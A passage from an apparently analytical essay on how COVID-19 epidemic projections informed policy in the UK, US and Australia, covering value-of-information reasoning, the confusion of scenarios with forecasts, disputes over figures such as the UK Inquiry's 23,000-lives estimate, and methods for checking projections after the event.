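The best it can do without knowing is 50, so the value of information is 18. That is the most the government should pay for research that would settle the question. In general,

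$$\text{value of information} = \min_a \sum_s P(s)\,C(a,s) \;-\; \sum_s P(s)\,\min_a C(a,s)$$

Real studies are less reliable than this. Suppose laboratory tests can predict whether the variant will be worse, but give the right answer only 80% of the time. If the tests suggest that it won't be worse, the chance of a worse variant falls from 40% to 14%, and opening has an expected cost of about 34. If they suggest that it will be worse, the government stays closed. The overall expected cost is about 41, so the tests are worth 9, half as much as certainty would be. Tests that were right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even after a reassuring result the chance of a worse variant would be 31% and the government would still stay closed.

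Suppose the information will arrive in a month, and staying closed until then adds 10 to the cost if the government later opens. The expected cost of waiting is $0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 50 = 38$, which is still much lower than 50. Waiting helps because the government can still open later, but if it opened in October, it couldn't undo a month of infections.

Uncertainties are worth resolving only if they could change the choice. Shea and colleagues looked for a factor that would change which option came out best for health in the models, and found no obvious one. Such a factor would have been a priority for research. More research could still have been useful to the county, because once closure has a cost, the decision depends on the number of infections, and the models disagreed about that number.

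### Planning for the worst case

Some officials prefer the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is 50 for staying closed and 120 for opening, so this rule also favours staying closed. But the rule does not account for probability. If the chance of the worse variant were 1%, opening would have an expected cost of 21, but the rule would still favour staying closed.

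A less extreme rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is the difference between the cost of the official's choice and the cost of the best choice in hindsight. Staying closed has a maximum regret of 30, if the variant never comes, and opening has a maximum regret of 70, if it does, so the official would again stay closed. But if opening cost only 75 with the variant, its maximum regret would be 25, and the official would open under this rule. Opening would also have the lower expected cost, at 42 against 50. Under the worst-case rule, the official would still stay closed, because 75 is more than 50.

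Worst-case rules make the most sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities, or when recovery from the worst outcome would be impossible. They are easy to misuse because the answer depends on how bad a case the modellers include. They also require a worst case for every option. Hallett (2025) recounts in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the British government used draft "reasonable worst-case" scenarios to argue publicly for the autumn 2020 lockdown. Those scenarios assumed no countermeasures. A fair comparison would have included a similarly pessimistic estimate of the harm from locking down.

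### Booster decisions in the United States

Showing that officials received projections is much easier than showing that the projections changed their minds. The US Scenario Modeling Hub is one of the better-documented cases. Loo and colleagues report that its members had presented results more than 22 times, to at least nine organisations, by September 2023, and identify two national decisions that the results influenced, both by the CDC's vaccine advisory committee.

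In November 2021, the committee recommended vaccinating children aged 5 to 11. The hub had projected that this would prevent 7% to 9% of cases, hospitalisations and deaths across all ages by mid-March 2022, even without a new variant. In 2022, the committee recommended bivalent boosters, which targeted both the original virus and Omicron, for most of the population instead of only people at high risk. Loo and colleagues say that Rounds 14 and 15 provided explicit evidence for this recommendation. Citing the committee's published recommendations, they report a projection that offering boosters to all adults would prevent more than 20% of hospitalisations and more than 15% of deaths, compared with offering them only to people aged 50 and over.

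That is good evidence that the committee considered the projections, but it doesn't show that they changed its decision, since members also had evidence on how well the vaccines worked and how safe they were. Loo and colleagues, who work on the hub, credit Round 14 with supporting the White House's push to have the boosters ready in September rather than November 2022. They acknowledge that they can't fully measure the hub's influence, and the White House could have wanted boosters before winter without seeing a model.

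In its own summary of Round 14, from July 2022, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub reported smaller benefits, projecting that the wider campaign would reduce hospitalisations by more than 15% and deaths by 10% over 50 weeks. Without a new variant, that meant 348,000 fewer hospitalisations and 43,000 fewer deaths. The two sets of percentages may differ because they come from different versions of the projections or cover different periods.

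The 95% interval for hospitalisations prevented ran from −64,000 to 759,000. Taken literally, the negative lower end means that offering boosters to more people might increase hospitalisations, but it may only reflect the hub's use of unpaired simulation runs in the comparison. The wider campaign can be the better choice even if the interval includes zero, because preventing an average of 348,000 hospitalisations is valuable if the campaign is cheap and safe.

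The projections didn't include that cost. If the wider campaign needed 50 million extra doses, it would use about 144 doses for each hospitalisation prevented. The committee could then have asked whether that was worthwhile, and whether it still would be if the boosters worked half as well.

### England's roadmap and Australia's thresholds

England's plan for leaving its third lockdown was closer to the example of waiting a month for information. The government published its roadmap in February 2021, with four steps at least five weeks apart. Before each step, ministers would check the progress of vaccination, how well the vaccines were working, the risk of a surge in hospital admissions, and any new variants. Modelling groups had projected the effects of faster and slower reopening schedules. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London discusses the roadmap in his account of vaccination modelling,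 which is part of his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

The five-week gaps gave officials time to see the effect of one step before deciding on the next. When the Delta variant spread in May and June, the government postponed the final step from 21 June to 19 July, which gave more people time to get their second dose. If it had fixed every date in February, it would have had to either reopen despite Delta or break its promises. Ministers clearly saw the modelling, but they also had a strong political reason to be cautious, because they had promised that this lockdown would be the last. It is therefore difficult to say how much the models slowed the reopening.

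Australia tied its reopening to vaccination rates instead of dates. In mid-2021, its national and state leaders agreed to ease restrictions when 70% of people aged 16 and over had received two doses, and to ease them further at 80%. The Doherty Institute in Melbourne had modelled outbreaks at several vaccination rates and under different degrees of restriction.

A simple calculation shows why a difference of ten percentage points might matter. Suppose R would be 3 with light restrictions and no vaccination, and vaccination reduces transmission by 80% among those who have it. If a share $v$ of the whole population is vaccinated, R is $3(1 - 0.8v)$:

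| Vaccinated | R | Further cut needed to bring R to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.80 | 44% |
| 70% | 1.32 | 24% |
| 80% | 1.08 | 7% |

With 50% of the population vaccinated, the government would need something like a lockdown to control an outbreak. At 80%, contact tracing and some limits on gatherings might be enough. But Australia's thresholds counted only people aged 16 and over, so reaching 80% meant vaccinating only about 64% of the whole population. At that coverage, the formula gives an R of 1.46.

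The Australian Treasury published an analysis alongside the Doherty Institute's, using the epidemic scenarios to estimate how often governments would need lockdowns at each level of vaccination coverage and how much they would cost. It concluded that short, early lockdowns would be cheaper than letting outbreaks grow and imposing longer ones later. The link between modelling and decision is clearer here than in the American and English cases because the leaders adopted thresholds that the modellers had compared. But the scenarios assumed the Delta variant, and Omicron arrived only weeks after New South Wales and Victoria had passed 80% coverage.

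### The comparison that British ministers didn't have

The UK Inquiry examined how the country's four governments used scientific and economic advice. Hallett, who chaired it, found that epidemic modelling was central to the scientific advice, but that ministers often failed to understand the difference between forecasts and scenarios. She also found that ministers had very little economic analysis to compare with it.

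John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who advised the government, told the Inquiry that modellers had been slow to study lockdown in detail. He hadn't been sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable, so his group spent less time on them in early March 2020 than it should have. In effect, the modellers were guessing what ministers would accept, and the ministers didn't know which options the modellers had ruled out. Officials can't choose an option that nobody has described to them. Hallett suggests that advisers should in future give decision-makers a range of options, with advice on each, and leave the choice to them.

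The gap in economic analysis lasted much longer. The Treasury was the UK government's main source of economic advice, and there was no economic equivalent of SAGE. The Treasury's chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the Inquiry that it had modelled some individual decisions, such as the effect of school closures on parents' ability to work. But it had no estimate of how many jobs or how much economic activity would be lost with a lockdown or without one.

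In September 2020, ministers were considering a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt the rise in infections. A briefing for the chancellor described its economic effects as "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly". The briefing did not include any analysis of what would happen to the economy without a lockdown.

Leaving out that alternative exaggerates the cost of a lockdown. Suppose a region normally produces £100 million a day, and would produce £80 million under a lockdown. If infections rose without a lockdown and frightened people stopped going to shops and restaurants, output might fall to £88 million anyway. The lockdown would then cost £8 million a day, not £20 million. If it also prevented a longer lockdown in November, it might cost nothing overall. This is the same error as comparing restrictions with an epidemic in which everyone carries on as normal,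 but here it makes restrictions look worse instead of better.

In October 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". In the same note, he asked what the government was achieving if it had no idea how many more times it would have to damage the economy. To answer that, he needed to compare how whole sequences of policies, such as one long lockdown or several short ones, would affect infections and the economy, which a projection of one lockdown couldn't show.

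HM Treasury (2023) told the Inquiry that economic analysis during the pandemic involved "an extraordinarily high degree of uncertainty". Lombardelli pointed in particular to uncertainty about human behaviour, and thought that a single model of the epidemic and the economy was unworkable. The Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19* identifies the Treasury's decision not to use such models as a key question for the Inquiry. Hallett accepted that combined models would be difficult to build, but heard evidence that it could be done and recommended developing them.

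This uncertainty was a poor reason to make no comparison at all. The epidemic models' assumptions about behaviour were also very uncertain, and SPI-M-O still published ranges. Even without an economic model, the Treasury could have calculated the cost at which a lockdown would stop being worthwhile, as with the values of $k$ for the American county. Ministers could then have judged whether the true cost was likely to be higher or lower.

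Having a model doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. In January 2021, officials gave departments a very simple epidemic model as a teaching tool. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, was alarmed that the Treasury had modified it and might use it to make decisions. She had already found "very substantial flaws" in another Treasury model. Ben Warner, an adviser to the prime minister, argued that the government should prepare for the next crisis by training people to do this work rather than building models in advance.

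Scotland and Wales had more formal arrangements. From April 2020, the Scottish Government considered four kinds of harm: from the virus itself, to other health care, to society and to the economy. A list like this makes a harm harder to overlook, but it doesn't provide a way to weigh one harm against another. Elizabeth Lloyd, an adviser to Scotland's first minister, said that the teams working on economic and COVID-19 harms didn't always seem to be hearing each other. In Wales, the government's chief economist told the Inquiry that it was hard to quantify the effects of packages of restrictions, partly because people changed their behaviour even without restrictions. Hallett found little evidence of substantive economic modelling in any of the four nations. She recommended that the Treasury be ready to model counterfactuals from the start of the next pandemic, and that governments routinely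 publish economic advice as well as scientific advice.

### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 lives?

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that a lockdown on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. Its summary said that modelling had "established" this reduction.

A complaint about this wording led to an exchange of letters in early 2026. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticises the word "established" for overstating the certainty of the result. It also reports a more serious problem with which policy was modelled. On 16 March 2020, the government had advised people to keep their distance and to stay at home if they or someone in their household had symptoms. Ferguson, whose evidence was one source of the 48%, confirmed to the regulator that the model had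 also moved this advice a week earlier, so the estimate was for a different policy from the one in the Inquiry's summary.

The difference could be large. Suppose infections triple each week when there are no measures, grow by half each week under the voluntary advice, and fall by 30% each week in a lockdown. Starting from 1,000 infections a day on 9 March, the daily numbers would be:

| Policy | 16 March | 23 March |
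|---|---|---|
| Advice on 16 March, lockdown on 23 March | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Lockdown on 16 March, no earlier advice | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| Advice on 9 March, lockdown on 16 March | 1,500 | 1,050 |

From 23 March, infections fall at the same rate in all three cases. Moving only the lockdown therefore prevents 53% of later infections, while moving both the lockdown and the advice prevents 77%. These growth rates are invented, but if the advice had any effect, the estimate of 23,000 is too high for moving the lockdown alone.

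Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive and that the main report had used more careful language. He noted that the academic paper behind the figure hadn't made clear that the voluntary measures moved as well. He also argued that the Inquiry's conclusion about the timing of the lockdown rested on all the evidence, not on one model, which is a reasonable defence of the conclusion but doesn't support the figure itself.

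Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further. In an analysis reported by Johnston (2026) in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, they argue that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact. They object that the model depends on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading and how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions, and that it combines the effects of legal restrictions and voluntary caution. These criticisms are fair, and the regulator's finding supports the last one. Their claim that the work wasn't a peer-reviewed study is weaker, because the 48% also comes from a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues in *Science Translational Medicine*.

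An article in UnHerd (2025) accuses the Inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Those studies could have been useful, but, as described earlier, such research has difficulty separating the effect of a lockdown from that of people already staying at home out of caution.

The estimate also covers only deaths. A full comparison would include the effects of an earlier lockdown on the economy and schools, which might have been beneficial. In the example, infections fall to 1,050 a day by 23 March if the advice and the lockdown both come a week earlier, and about four weeks later with the actual dates. A government that lifted its lockdown at a fixed number of infections could therefore have started it a week earlier and ended it four weeks earlier, shortening it by three weeks. Moving only the lockdown would have shortened it by about one week.

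Those savings depend on the government having a rule for when to reopen. According to the UK Covid Inquiry, none of the four governments had a strategy for leaving lockdown when they entered it.

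## Presenting projections so that they are not read as predictions

British ministers confused scenarios with forecasts, and so did journalists, campaigners and scientists, often even when the modellers had stated their conditions clearly. It is easy to shorten "If nobody acts, 500,000 people will die" to "500,000 people will die", but the shorter claim is no longer true once somebody acts.

### Imperial College's Report 9

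The best-known case is *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), Imperial College London's ninth report on COVID-19, dated 16 March. It simulated the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States under several policies. In the simulation where governments did nothing and people carried on as normal, the virus infected 81% of the population and killed about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These totals left out any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

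Report 9 also simulated "mitigation", in which people with symptoms isolate, their households quarantine and people over 70 reduce their contacts. This roughly halved deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States, but peak demand for intensive care beds was still eight times what the two countries could supply. In one set of simulations, three stronger packages, in which the whole population kept its distance, cut British deaths from 510,000 to 98,000, 53,000 and 39,000.

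Ferguson and colleagues called the do-nothing case unlikely and expected people to change their behaviour even without orders. But they put the word "unlikely" in brackets at the start of a long paragraph and gave the death tolls at the end, after the words "we would predict". A later critique, *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, quotes the figure of 510,000 deaths with the condition that nothing is done, but still calls it a prediction, as Ferguson and colleagues had.

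Some journalists correctly reported the policy condition attached to each projection. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) reported more than half a million British deaths "with no mitigating measures at all" and 250,000 under the government's previous plan. But an April article from the World Economic Forum (2020) said Imperial projected up to 260,000 deaths if no action was taken, which is about half Imperial's actual figure and close to its figure for mitigation.

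On 25 March, two days after lockdown began, Ferguson told MPs that Britain might have fewer than 20,000 deaths. This figure was for a country in lockdown, so he was not retracting his first one, although some people thought he was and Truth or Fiction (2020) published a fact check of the claim. Because Britain did lock down, the new figure could be compared with actual deaths, and it was much too low. England alone had about 48,000 deaths in the first wave, if the Inquiry's 23,000 is 48% of the total.

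Most critics criticized the projection of 510,000 deaths instead. The Ferret's *Fact check* (2020) examined a widely shared graphic that listed 500,000 COVID-19 deaths among Ferguson's failed predictions, and found similar claims in The Spectator and National Review. The Ferret rated the claim false because the figure assumed the government took no action.

A more serious complaint is that nobody could test the do-nothing figure. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* argues that modellers typically projected what would happen without a policy but not with it, so governments that acted could never find out whether the warning had been realistic. This criticism is right about the do-nothing figure of 510,000, but Report 9 also included projections with strong measures. Even *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, which defends the early models, accepts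 that modellers could have said outright that the worst case would never occur in practice.

### The IHME model

Report 9 looked too pessimistic when its projection was read without its condition, and the model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) looked too optimistic for the same reason. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus, cited the IHME model at a briefing on 29 March 2020. By early April, it projected that the first American wave would end in May with about 60,000 deaths, but 107,000 people had died by the end of that month.

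Schroeder (2021) points out in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* that the projection of 60,000 was based on "full social distancing" until 30 May, which meant strict stay-at-home orders, closed schools and nonessential businesses, and severe limits on travel. The model also assumed that any state without these measures would adopt them within seven days, but much of the country never did.

IHME described its results as forecasts, but also as projections that depended on social distancing. Its director, Christopher Murray, said "We were willing to make a forecast" and was surprised that most states hadn't imposed social distancing measures. In its website guidance, IHME also used the word "forecasting" and said the purpose was to help hospitals prepare. But the heading on the site was "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and IHME warned in a paper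 that the results wouldn't be valid unless every state enforced distancing vigorously.

Schroeder thinks the model is best read as a conditional projection. The condition was in the title, and IHME never argued that all the states would meet it, as it would have needed to do if it were making a forecast. On this reading, the death toll doesn't refute the model, because the country didn't do what the model assumed. The projected 60,000 deaths were close to a best case, and Americans who took that figure as the expected toll missed a much grimmer message. Schroeder also criticises the White House for using the model to support a short extension of much weaker measures, because the model included no projection for them.

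This account explains well how people should have used the number, but it is less convincing about what IHME meant by it. Murray's surprise suggests that he expected the states to act. Schroeder, a former visiting fellow at IHME who has written with Murray, relied only on published material and accepts that IHME could have explained the model better.

In a headline, Politico blamed "overly optimistic" modelling for distorting the Trump administration's response, and Vox asked why anyone was still listening to an IHME model that "keeps being wrong". IHME later published three scenarios side by side. In one, nearly everyone wore masks; in another, states steadily eased their restrictions; and in the third, states reimposed restrictions whenever deaths reached a threshold. Readers who see three death tolls together have to ask why they differ.

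### The slide with 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. At the press conference, Patrick Vallance showed a chart of winter scenarios from several modelling groups, all of which assumed no new measures. Most public attention went to the highest curve, which came from Public Health England and Cambridge and peaked at about 4,000 deaths a day.

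Carl Heneghan and Daniel Howdon soon pointed out that this curve was several weeks old and already wrong. It showed about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November. There were 1,771 deaths in the week ending 6 November, or about 250 a day, according to a government paper in the evidence from HM Treasury. The official planning scenario for that winter, set out in the same paper, peaked at 5,200 deaths a week, or about 740 a day, which was less than a fifth of the figure that the public remembered.

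Vallance had presented the curves as scenarios, and had also shown a six-week projection based on recent trends. He told MPs three days later that he regretted it if the chart had frightened people. Rising hospital admissions and the shorter projection were worrying enough to make the case for lockdown without the top curve. After the Alpha variant spread, UK deaths exceeded 1,200 a day in January 2021, well above the official planning scenario.

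But those arguments also show that the 4,000 figure was unnecessary. The modellers assumed that the government would do nothing more, which was reasonable for a decision about lockdown. The mistake was to keep showing the curve after four weeks of data had contradicted it, at an event where most viewers would remember one number. The UK Statistics Authority responded by calling on the government to promptly publish the data and assumptions behind such figures.

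### Omicron and the missing mild scenarios

The dispute over Omicron in December 2021 was about which scenarios the modellers chose to show. After his exchange with Graham Medley, Fraser Nelson concluded that ministers were seeing only outcomes bad enough to justify restrictions. The published projections for a winter without further measures peaked at between 600 and 6,000 deaths a day. England added no further measures, and deaths across the UK peaked below 300 a day.

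Medley's focus on situations that require a decision makes sense for a minister who wants to know what restrictions would achieve. If the variant is too mild for anyone to consider restrictions, modelling them is a waste of time. The modellers pointed out that some groups had also included milder versions.

Publishing only some scenarios can mislead people who read them as the full range of what might happen. Suppose four versions of a variant are equally likely, with peaks of 300, 800, 2,500 and 6,000 deaths a day, and ministers would consider restrictions only above 1,000. If modellers publish only the two scenarios above that threshold, the average peak is 4,250 deaths a day, compared with 2,400 across all four. Readers also won't learn that there is an even chance restrictions will be unnecessary. Ministers need to know this too, because it affects whether they should act now or wait.

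Some evidence on the milder possibilities was available at the time. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* argues that South Africa's experience was enough to build a simple model of what would happen in Britain under light restrictions. The model might not have been reliable, since South Africa has a younger population and had been through different waves, but officials could have published it next to the others with that warning.

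Nelson's suspicion was partly about motive, and governments do use scenarios to persuade. In *Evaluation and communication of pandemic scenarios* (2024), Gerlee, Thorén, Saxne Jöud and ten colleagues describe the "flatten the curve" charts of spring 2020 as narrative devices. The charts contrasted hospital admissions with and without distancing to persuade people to keep their distance. If people did so, the charts had achieved their purpose, even if the epidemic ended up far from the frightening curve. The researchers warn that such scenarios can damage trust in the long run if the assumptions aren't public, and they want modellers to state what each scenario is for. In December 2021, a line explaining that the scenarios covered only cases in which ministers might have to act would have answered much of Nelson's question.

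### Which of the failures were forecasts?

The broadest attack on epidemic modelling came in June 2020. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, argued that forecasters had a poor record before the pandemic and a worse one during it, and that governments had done great harm by trusting them. Many of their examples were conditional:

| Example | Projected deaths | Condition | What happened |
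|---|---|---|---|
| BSE ("mad cow disease") in British sheep | Up to 150,000 | BSE had infected sheep and was spreading between flocks | No known epidemic in sheep |
| Swine flu in the UK, 2009 | 3,100 to 65,000 | No effective response | 457 deaths, with vaccination of high-risk groups |
| Georgia, April 2020 | Over 23,000 | The state lifted restrictions gradually | 896 deaths in a month |
| United States, May 2020 | 350,000 by the end of June | States reopened | About 122,700 deaths |
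| United States, June 2020 | 200,000 by some time in September | Daily deaths didn't rise | The toll passed 200,000 on 22 September |

The BSE example is the weakest. Hellewell (2021), in *Is COVID-19 forecasting bad, or are you just projecting?*, quotes the original paper, whose stated aim was to explore what would happen "given the pessimistic assumption that infection has occurred". In their first version, Ioannidis and colleagues attributed the 150,000 deaths to foot-and-mouth disease, the same mistake as in the graphic that The Ferret checked. They later corrected the disease but kept the comparison. Hellewell also thinks the swine flu comparison is unfair, although he accepts that the assumed death rate was too high.

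The reopening examples are harder to dismiss because the states did reopen, and a projection can fail when its condition comes true. But the hospital that published the Georgia figure had written that lifting restrictions over the next month "can result in over 23,000 deaths", and the month refers to when restrictions would be lifted, not when all the deaths would occur. The 350,000 came from a news report of a University of Pennsylvania model in which reopening added 233,000 deaths. That leaves 117,000 without reopening, which is within 5% of the actual toll. Many people stayed cautious after their states reopened, so the early summer may have been closer to the scenario without reopening. The last row of the table was correct, though nobody could know that in June.

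Other examples were real forecasts. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel said in late March that the United States would have 100 million cases in four weeks, which was far too high. Ioannidis and colleagues also report a test of four models that predicted each state's deaths one day ahead. In most states, the predictions were within 10% of the actual number less than a fifth of the time. That is a hard test when numbers are small, because a state that averages five deaths a day will have exactly five on only about 18% of days. The intervals are stronger evidence against the models, because only one of the four had 95% intervals that contained the outcome nearly as often as they should, and it wasn't IHME's. Schroeder's defence doesn't apply to these one-day forecasts, because distancing can't change the next day's deaths.

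Later evaluations support this part of the criticism, at least for cases. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming cases would stay the same. The death forecasts described earlier were considerably better, especially when combined, so "failed" is too sweeping.

The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) that IHME's flaws weren't typical of serious models, and that critics of Ferguson had been treating upper bounds as forecasts. He also noted that Ioannidis had forecast in April that there would be fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season. In the next draft, Ioannidis called that statement foolish and explained what had gone wrong, including that he hadn't known how badly nursing homes would be hit.

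People also misread a projection by Ioannidis as a prediction. In March 2020 he had published a calculation in which 10,000 Americans died if 1% of the population caught the virus. He and his co-authors call that reading a gross distortion, because the article had set the 10,000 beside a scenario with tens of millions of deaths to show how little anyone knew. They were right to object, but the modellers whose projections they list in their tables could have made the same objection.

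The strongest argument Ioannidis and colleagues make is about the harm from acting on the wrong kind of number. New York's governor had warned that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. In the meantime, officials had sent thousands of infected patients to nursing homes to free up beds. Ioannidis and colleagues blame bad forecasts for these transfers. If the 140,000 was a projection without restrictions, it was a sensible number for deciding on a lockdown. But hospitals needed a forecast that took the lockdown into account, since an overestimate could lead them to discharge people who should have stayed.

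Hellewell, who had worked on forecasts at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, also criticises fellow modellers. He calls it "quite evasive" for them to answer every complaint by saying that they make projections, not forecasts. That answer is correct for the 510,000 figure, but a modeller who gives it for every number is asking the public to trust unchecked work. Methods for checking projections exist, but modellers rarely used them before or during the pandemic.

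### What users said they needed

These disputes were mostly British and American, but *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 143 people from 46 countries who had taken part in discussions of COVID-19 policy, and interviews with 13. Respondents most often reported communicating the projected impact of interventions (65%), followed closely by the epidemic's peak (64%) and the number of people infected (62%). The paper uses "forecast" for all three, although the first is a comparison between scenarios.

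In high-income countries, 72% of respondents valued seeing uncertainty presented explicitly, compared with 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 23% in low-income countries. Almost half of the respondents in the two poorer groups (47%) said that their colleagues didn't understand the modelling methods, compared with 3% in high-income countries. Respondents in poorer countries may therefore have valued the presentation of uncertainty less because the charts were hard to read, so this result doesn't justify giving officials there a single number.

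In the interviews, people's trust in a projection depended more on their relationship with the modellers and on whether the work fitted local conditions than on its statistical sophistication. Christen and colleagues recommend placing modellers inside response teams, choosing the outputs with the people who will use them, and investing in basic health data. The percentages are rough because the respondents were a convenience sample recalling events from years before, and each income group must have been fairly small.

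### Keeping the condition with the number

Modellers should state the condition a projection depends on in the same sentence as the result, and in the title of any chart, since people copy charts without the surrounding text. A headline for Report 9 could have been "Strong measures could cut British deaths from 510,000 to below 100,000". IHME's experience suggests that a heading isn't enough if the page has only one death toll, so modellers should publish at least two scenarios together. One reader of Gelman's post suggested labelling every figure as either assuming no change in policy or anticipating the changes that governments are likely to make. With these labels, a hospital manager and a minister would each know which figure to use.

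Modellers should also show the difference between options directly. In the earlier example of paired simulation runs, boosters prevent an average of 2,000 admissions. If admissions without boosters average 10,000, the results are:

| | Average admissions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without boosters | 10,000 | 4,100 to 15,900 |
| With boosters | 8,000 | 2,100 to 13,900 |
| Prevented by boosters | 2,000 | 140 to 3,860 |

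The third row shows that boosters almost certainly help, and it is the hardest row to mistake for a prediction of how the winter will go. An official who sees only the first two rows may decide that boosters make no difference, because the intervals in those rows overlap almost completely.

Modellers should state how likely each scenario's conditions are, except for the policy decision itself, which, as Kucharski argued, the analysis shouldn't try to predict. For a new variant, they might write "we think there is a 10% to 30% chance that it is this severe". If nobody can give a rough range, they should write that they haven't estimated the probability, so that readers don't assume all the scenarios are equally likely. If they include a do-nothing scenario, they should say plainly that nobody expects it to happen.

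Finally, modellers should state when they will review their assumptions or withdraw a projection. The October slide could have included a rule that the modellers would withdraw any curve if recorded deaths fell outside its interval for two weeks running. The government paper with the winter planning scenario did something similar by dropping an older comparison with an unmitigated epidemic because it was out of date. The British government's web page for Report 9 has a notice that some of the information "may have been superseded", but readers can't tell which parts. A more useful notice would list the assumptions most likely to change, such as the report's estimate that the virus kills 0.9% of the people it infects, and give a date for reviewing each one.

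## Checking projections after the event

A date for reviewing a projection's assumptions is only useful if someone then compares the projection with what happened. That comparison is simple for a forecast, which has no conditions attached, but harder for a scenario projection, because its conditions rarely occur exactly. When modellers publish four scenarios, at most one can come true.

### Two errors that can hide each other

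Suppose modellers project that a state's hospitals will admit 10,000 people over the winter if vaccine coverage reaches 50%. Coverage reaches only 40%, and hospitals admit 11,000. If they would have admitted 8,000 at 50% coverage, the projection was 2,000 too high, but it looks 1,000 too low when compared with actual admissions because coverage was lower than the projection assumed.

In *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025), Howerton and Lessler split the visible gap between a projection and the outcome into two parts. Let $M(x)$ be the model's projection under condition $x$, and $W(x)$ what would really happen under it. If $x_s$ is the condition in the scenario and $x_r$ is the real one, then

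$$\underbrace{M(x_s) - W(x_r)}_{\text{visible gap}} = \underbrace{M(x_s) - W(x_s)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{W(x_s) - W(x_r)}_{\text{scenario error}}$$

In the example, the model error is 10,000 − 8,000 = +2,000 and the scenario error is 8,000 − 11,000 = −3,000, so the visible gap is only −1,000. Howerton and Lessler suggest also adding the absolute values of the two errors, which gives a total error of 5,000.

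The errors can also have the same sign and add together. If coverage had reached 60% and hospitals had admitted 5,000 people, the scenario error would have been +3,000 and the visible gap +5,000. The model would have looked very inaccurate, although its own error would still have been 2,000.

Howerton and Lessler argue that model error matters most, because officials make decisions using the projections for the stated conditions. This error can't be measured directly when a scenario assumed 50% coverage but real coverage was 40%, because it depends on the 8,000 admissions that would have occurred at 50%. Rerunning the model at 40% gives a measurable error, but that may differ from the error at 50%. For example, two models could both project 1,500 too many admissions at 40%, while at 50% one projects 2,000 too many and the other is exactly right.

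### Three ways to estimate model error

The simplest method is to find the scenario closest to what happened and compare its projection with the outcome. The evaluator has to decide how close a scenario must be to qualify. A loose rule counts scenario error as model error, but a strict one may leave no scenarios to check. If actual coverage was 40% and the closest scenario assumed 50%, this method would give an error of −1,000, which has the wrong sign.

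Another method uses the differences in coverage between states. The modellers rerun the model for each state with its real coverage and record the errors. If the model is 1,000 too high in states with 30% coverage and 1,500 too high in states with 40%, the trend suggests it would be 2,000 too high at 50%. But by then the modellers know what happened and have a reason to make their model look good, so Howerton and Lessler suggest building a simple stand-in for each model in advance that can reproduce its projection at any level of coverage.

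The remaining method uses outcomes from other places to estimate what would have happened in the scenario. Suppose that states of the same size had 300 fewer admissions for each extra percentage point of coverage. By this estimate, a state that had 11,000 admissions at 40% coverage would have had 8,000 at 50%, and the evaluator can compare the projection of 10,000 with that figure.

This only works if coverage caused the difference in admissions. People in highly vaccinated states may also be more careful. If the vaccine accounts for only 100 of the 300 fewer admissions, raising coverage to 50% would have left the state with 10,000 admissions, and the model had no error. The evaluator therefore has to adjust for other differences between states, which is easier for a whole season's admissions than for each week's.

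Howerton and Lessler tested all three methods on simulated epidemics, where they could calculate the outcomes that nobody sees in real life. They simulated 50 places with an R between 2 and 3 and vaccine coverage between 30% and 50%. Imperfect models then projected the total number of infections in each place at 30% and at 50% coverage.

Using the closest scenario gave biased estimates of model error, and the bias grew with the gap between the assumed and real coverage. Rerunning the models and estimating outcomes from other places were about equally good at estimating the average error, but both were less reliable for the full spread of errors across places. A statistical test found no significant difference between the estimated and true spreads in 14 of 20 combinations of model and scenario for reruns, and in 10 of 20 for outcomes estimated from other places.

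Real evaluations will probably do worse than the simulated ones. The models in the simulation had much the same structure as the world they were projecting, the data were perfect, and in some tests the researchers gave the methods each place's true R. The researchers also assumed that modellers would always rerun their models honestly. Partly for this reason, they generally prefer to estimate outcomes from other places, even though reruns did better in the simulation. They favour reruns when a simple statistical curve would miss something important, such as herd immunity, and think that using both methods is safest.

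### How accurate the US hub's projections were

An earlier paper by Howerton, Lessler and many colleagues, *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, used the closest-scenario method. It covers the 14 rounds that the hub released publicly between February 2021 and November 2022.

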